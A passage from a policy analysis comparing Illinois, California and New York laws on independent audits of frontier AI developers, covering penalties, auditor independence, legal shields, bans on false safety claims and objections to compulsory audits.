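| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
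| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California and New York, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins, the developer is describing its own policy, and neither state requires an audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law left out the third-party audits included in earlier versions. The state also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

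The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Each must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

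The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, reporting and disclosure. Those rules require the developer to follow its own framework, so a company that skips a promised test may be breaking the law. The framework must cover internal use of models and the security of unreleased weights, both of which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave out. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

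The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

A company therefore can't withhold an unfavourable report, which it could do with a voluntary audit. But it still chooses and pays the auditor. It also redacts the report, including the copy it sends to state officials, though it must describe and justify the redactions where it can. Illinois has therefore dealt with the publication problem better than with the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

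Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum first penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit, at AAL-2, to cost about the same. A company that considered only the audit fee and the fine would have little reason to comply in the first year, but more once the maximum rose to $3 million. A large developer would probably care more about publicity, a lawsuit by the state and questions from other governments than about the fine.

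OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*. A company that already commissions reviews may back such a law so that its competitors bear the same cost, or because it prefers a compliance audit by a firm of its choice to a stricter law.

### California's approved auditors and the legal shield

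Governments can also reward companies that choose an audit, for example with a legal shield that makes it harder for injured people to win a lawsuit against a certified company. California considered a strong shield in Senate Bill 813, which Fathom proposed, but enacted a much weaker one on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill changed. An early version let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence to liability. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final law, the fact that an approved audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

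These changes affect what an audit is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $2 million. A $1 million audit would be worth buying if the resulting certificate blocked every such lawsuit. If the audit reduced the expected loss by only a quarter, it would save $500,000, which is less than it cost.

Weaker legal protection may still produce better audits. A certificate that blocks lawsuits protects a developer equally well whether the certifier is strict or lenient, so developers have an incentive to look for a lenient one. When an audit is only relevant evidence, a court can consider who did it and what they examined, so a careful audit helps more in a lawsuit than a superficial one. However, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes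 that the exact meaning of "relevant evidence" is unclear, and developers may not pay much for protection they can't predict.

Under SB 813, California will designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers don't have to hire one, and those that refuse face no penalty. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates but may not link payment to results. They must report to the state every year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence.

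A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with California law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations, which should make it harder for a company to present a narrow audit as a broad one.

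California narrowed the bill's definition of an audit during drafting. Earlier wording covered whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The final wording covers internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An examination of whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 requires would probably count. A test of whether its model can plan a cyberattack might not, unless the test was part of assessing those controls.

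### From voluntary to compulsory in California and New York

Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to implement them faster. The criteria for IVOs are now due by 1 May 2027, and the auditor registry opens on 1 December 2027, according to Mondaq's list of deadlines. Newsom also asked experts whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and check their safety frameworks. California's decisions matter beyond the state because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

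The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would replace much of the voluntary approach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

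These powers would influence a developer's decision far more than a $1 million fine. A company might accept the fine as a cost of doing business, but it couldn't treat an order to shut down its main product that way. The threat of such an order would also give auditors' findings more weight, as the regulator's harshest penalties did in Gujarat.

A proposed successor to New York's RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and could limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) reports that the state also plans to have its own research centre test models. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and lawmakers are expected to consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency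 Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The California recommendations and the New York proposal are not law, and a federal law could still change the states' plans. Illinois has prepared for this by allowing developers to follow federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Those rules would have to require independent audits and incident reports. The White House accord seems unlikely to qualify because it doesn't require incident reports.

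### Penalties for false safety claims

Laws against false claims can penalize companies for dishonesty, even those that refuse an audit. American consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A chatbot company that falsely advertises an independent audit could break this law without an AI-specific rule.

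But consumer law fits catastrophic risks badly, since a claim about safeguards against biological weapons may not affect which product a customer buys.

Illinois bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York, too, bars materially misleading claims about catastrophic risks, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

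A ban like this deters false pledges better when companies are more likely to get caught. If a false claim has a 10% chance of being exposed and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000. If a yearly audit raises that chance to 60%, the expected penalty rises to $600,000. Illinois's ban and audit requirement are therefore more effective together than either would be alone.

The Illinois rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exemption, developers might stop publishing risk assessments for fear that a later discovery would prove them wrong. But it also makes it harder to punish a company that believed its own weak tests, because the state would have to show that relying on those tests was unreasonable.

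Companies can also avoid false claims by making vague ones. "We take safety seriously" is hard to disprove, but a promise to test every model for four weeks is clearly broken if a developer stops after three. A ban on false claims could therefore make honest companies less specific, unless the law also requires them to give details. The Illinois Act partly does this by requiring companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved.

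### What buyers, investors and insurers ask for

The simplest way to reward certification is for buyers to require it, as most Bulgarian government tenders did with ISO 9001. Customers who ask for SOC 2 reports give AI developers a similar reason to have their data security audited, but these requests don't require anyone to examine the developers' tests for dangerous abilities.

California's government has written guidelines for buying AI products since 2023. In March 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to ensure that the state's purchases and use of AI protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. Violations would harm the people state agencies serve, and an agency can reasonably check for these risks before it buys. The state could also use its purchases to demand evidence about catastrophic risks, but in September it chose to build a supply of approved auditors without requiring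 developers to hire them.

SB 813 may increase the value of certificates that companies already hold. The state must try to accept existing audits that meet its requirements, so that companies don't have to pay twice. Mondaq suggests that work done for ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 could help a company, but stresses that it won't count automatically.

Evidence about investors is mixed. A law firm's article on Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has had an AI audit, what the audit found and how the company fixed the problems, but this doesn't show what investors demand. Basu writes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If investors accept that combination, they may care more about growth than about whether an outsider has certified the company's safety.

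Insurers that want to limit their liability for AI mistakes may eventually cover only companies that pass an examination, but this is still a forecast. Excluding AI mistakes from coverage is cheaper for an insurer, because it doesn't have to find out whether the customer is careful. For now, buyers mostly reward developers for protecting customers, while the pressure to have catastrophic risks audited comes mainly from governments.

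### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics of compulsory audits worry that companies will do only what is needed to pass. The Illinois law is particularly vulnerable to this because it requires companies to be audited against frameworks they wrote themselves. Making the promises in those frameworks enforceable may therefore encourage companies to promise less.

Illinois requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise becomes weaker. But the law sets no minimum standard for testing and no limit on acceptable risk. California's proposal for state-set standards would address these gaps more directly, if the state had people who could write good ones.

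Another objection is that audits cost small companies proportionally more. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, but 20% for one with revenue of $5 million. The existing state laws avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. They also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group can't avoid those duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. California's proposed standards for all AI companies would need similar distinctions, or they could protect the largest developers from competition.

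A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem at first. Malackowski and Malackowski complain that Illinois has described "a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins also expect few qualified candidates initially, partly because AI safety researchers may lack the independence that the Act requires. METR, for example, uses developers' models for free, which could raise the question of whether it has a financial interest in them.

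Few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them, and Illinois has given the industry until 2028. A shortage could even make auditors more independent for a while, because a qualified evaluator with a waiting list has less reason to be lenient to keep a client. But if the shortage leads developers to hire firms that know only how to check paperwork, the audits will be easy to pass. The European Code excuses developers that looked for evaluators and found none, but the Illinois audit rule has no such exception.

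Finally, a law may fix rules before anyone knows which ones work. The computing threshold is one example. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. A developer could then train an equally capable model without coming under any of the three state laws.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by leaving the details to people who can revise them more easily. Illinois requires audits to follow accepted standards and best practices, which can change without a new law, and its emergency management agency will recommend updates to the Act every year from 2029. California's agency must regularly review its criteria for IVOs. However, somebody has to decide what best practice is, and if developers and the auditors they pay decide, the standard could settle at whatever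 most companies already do.
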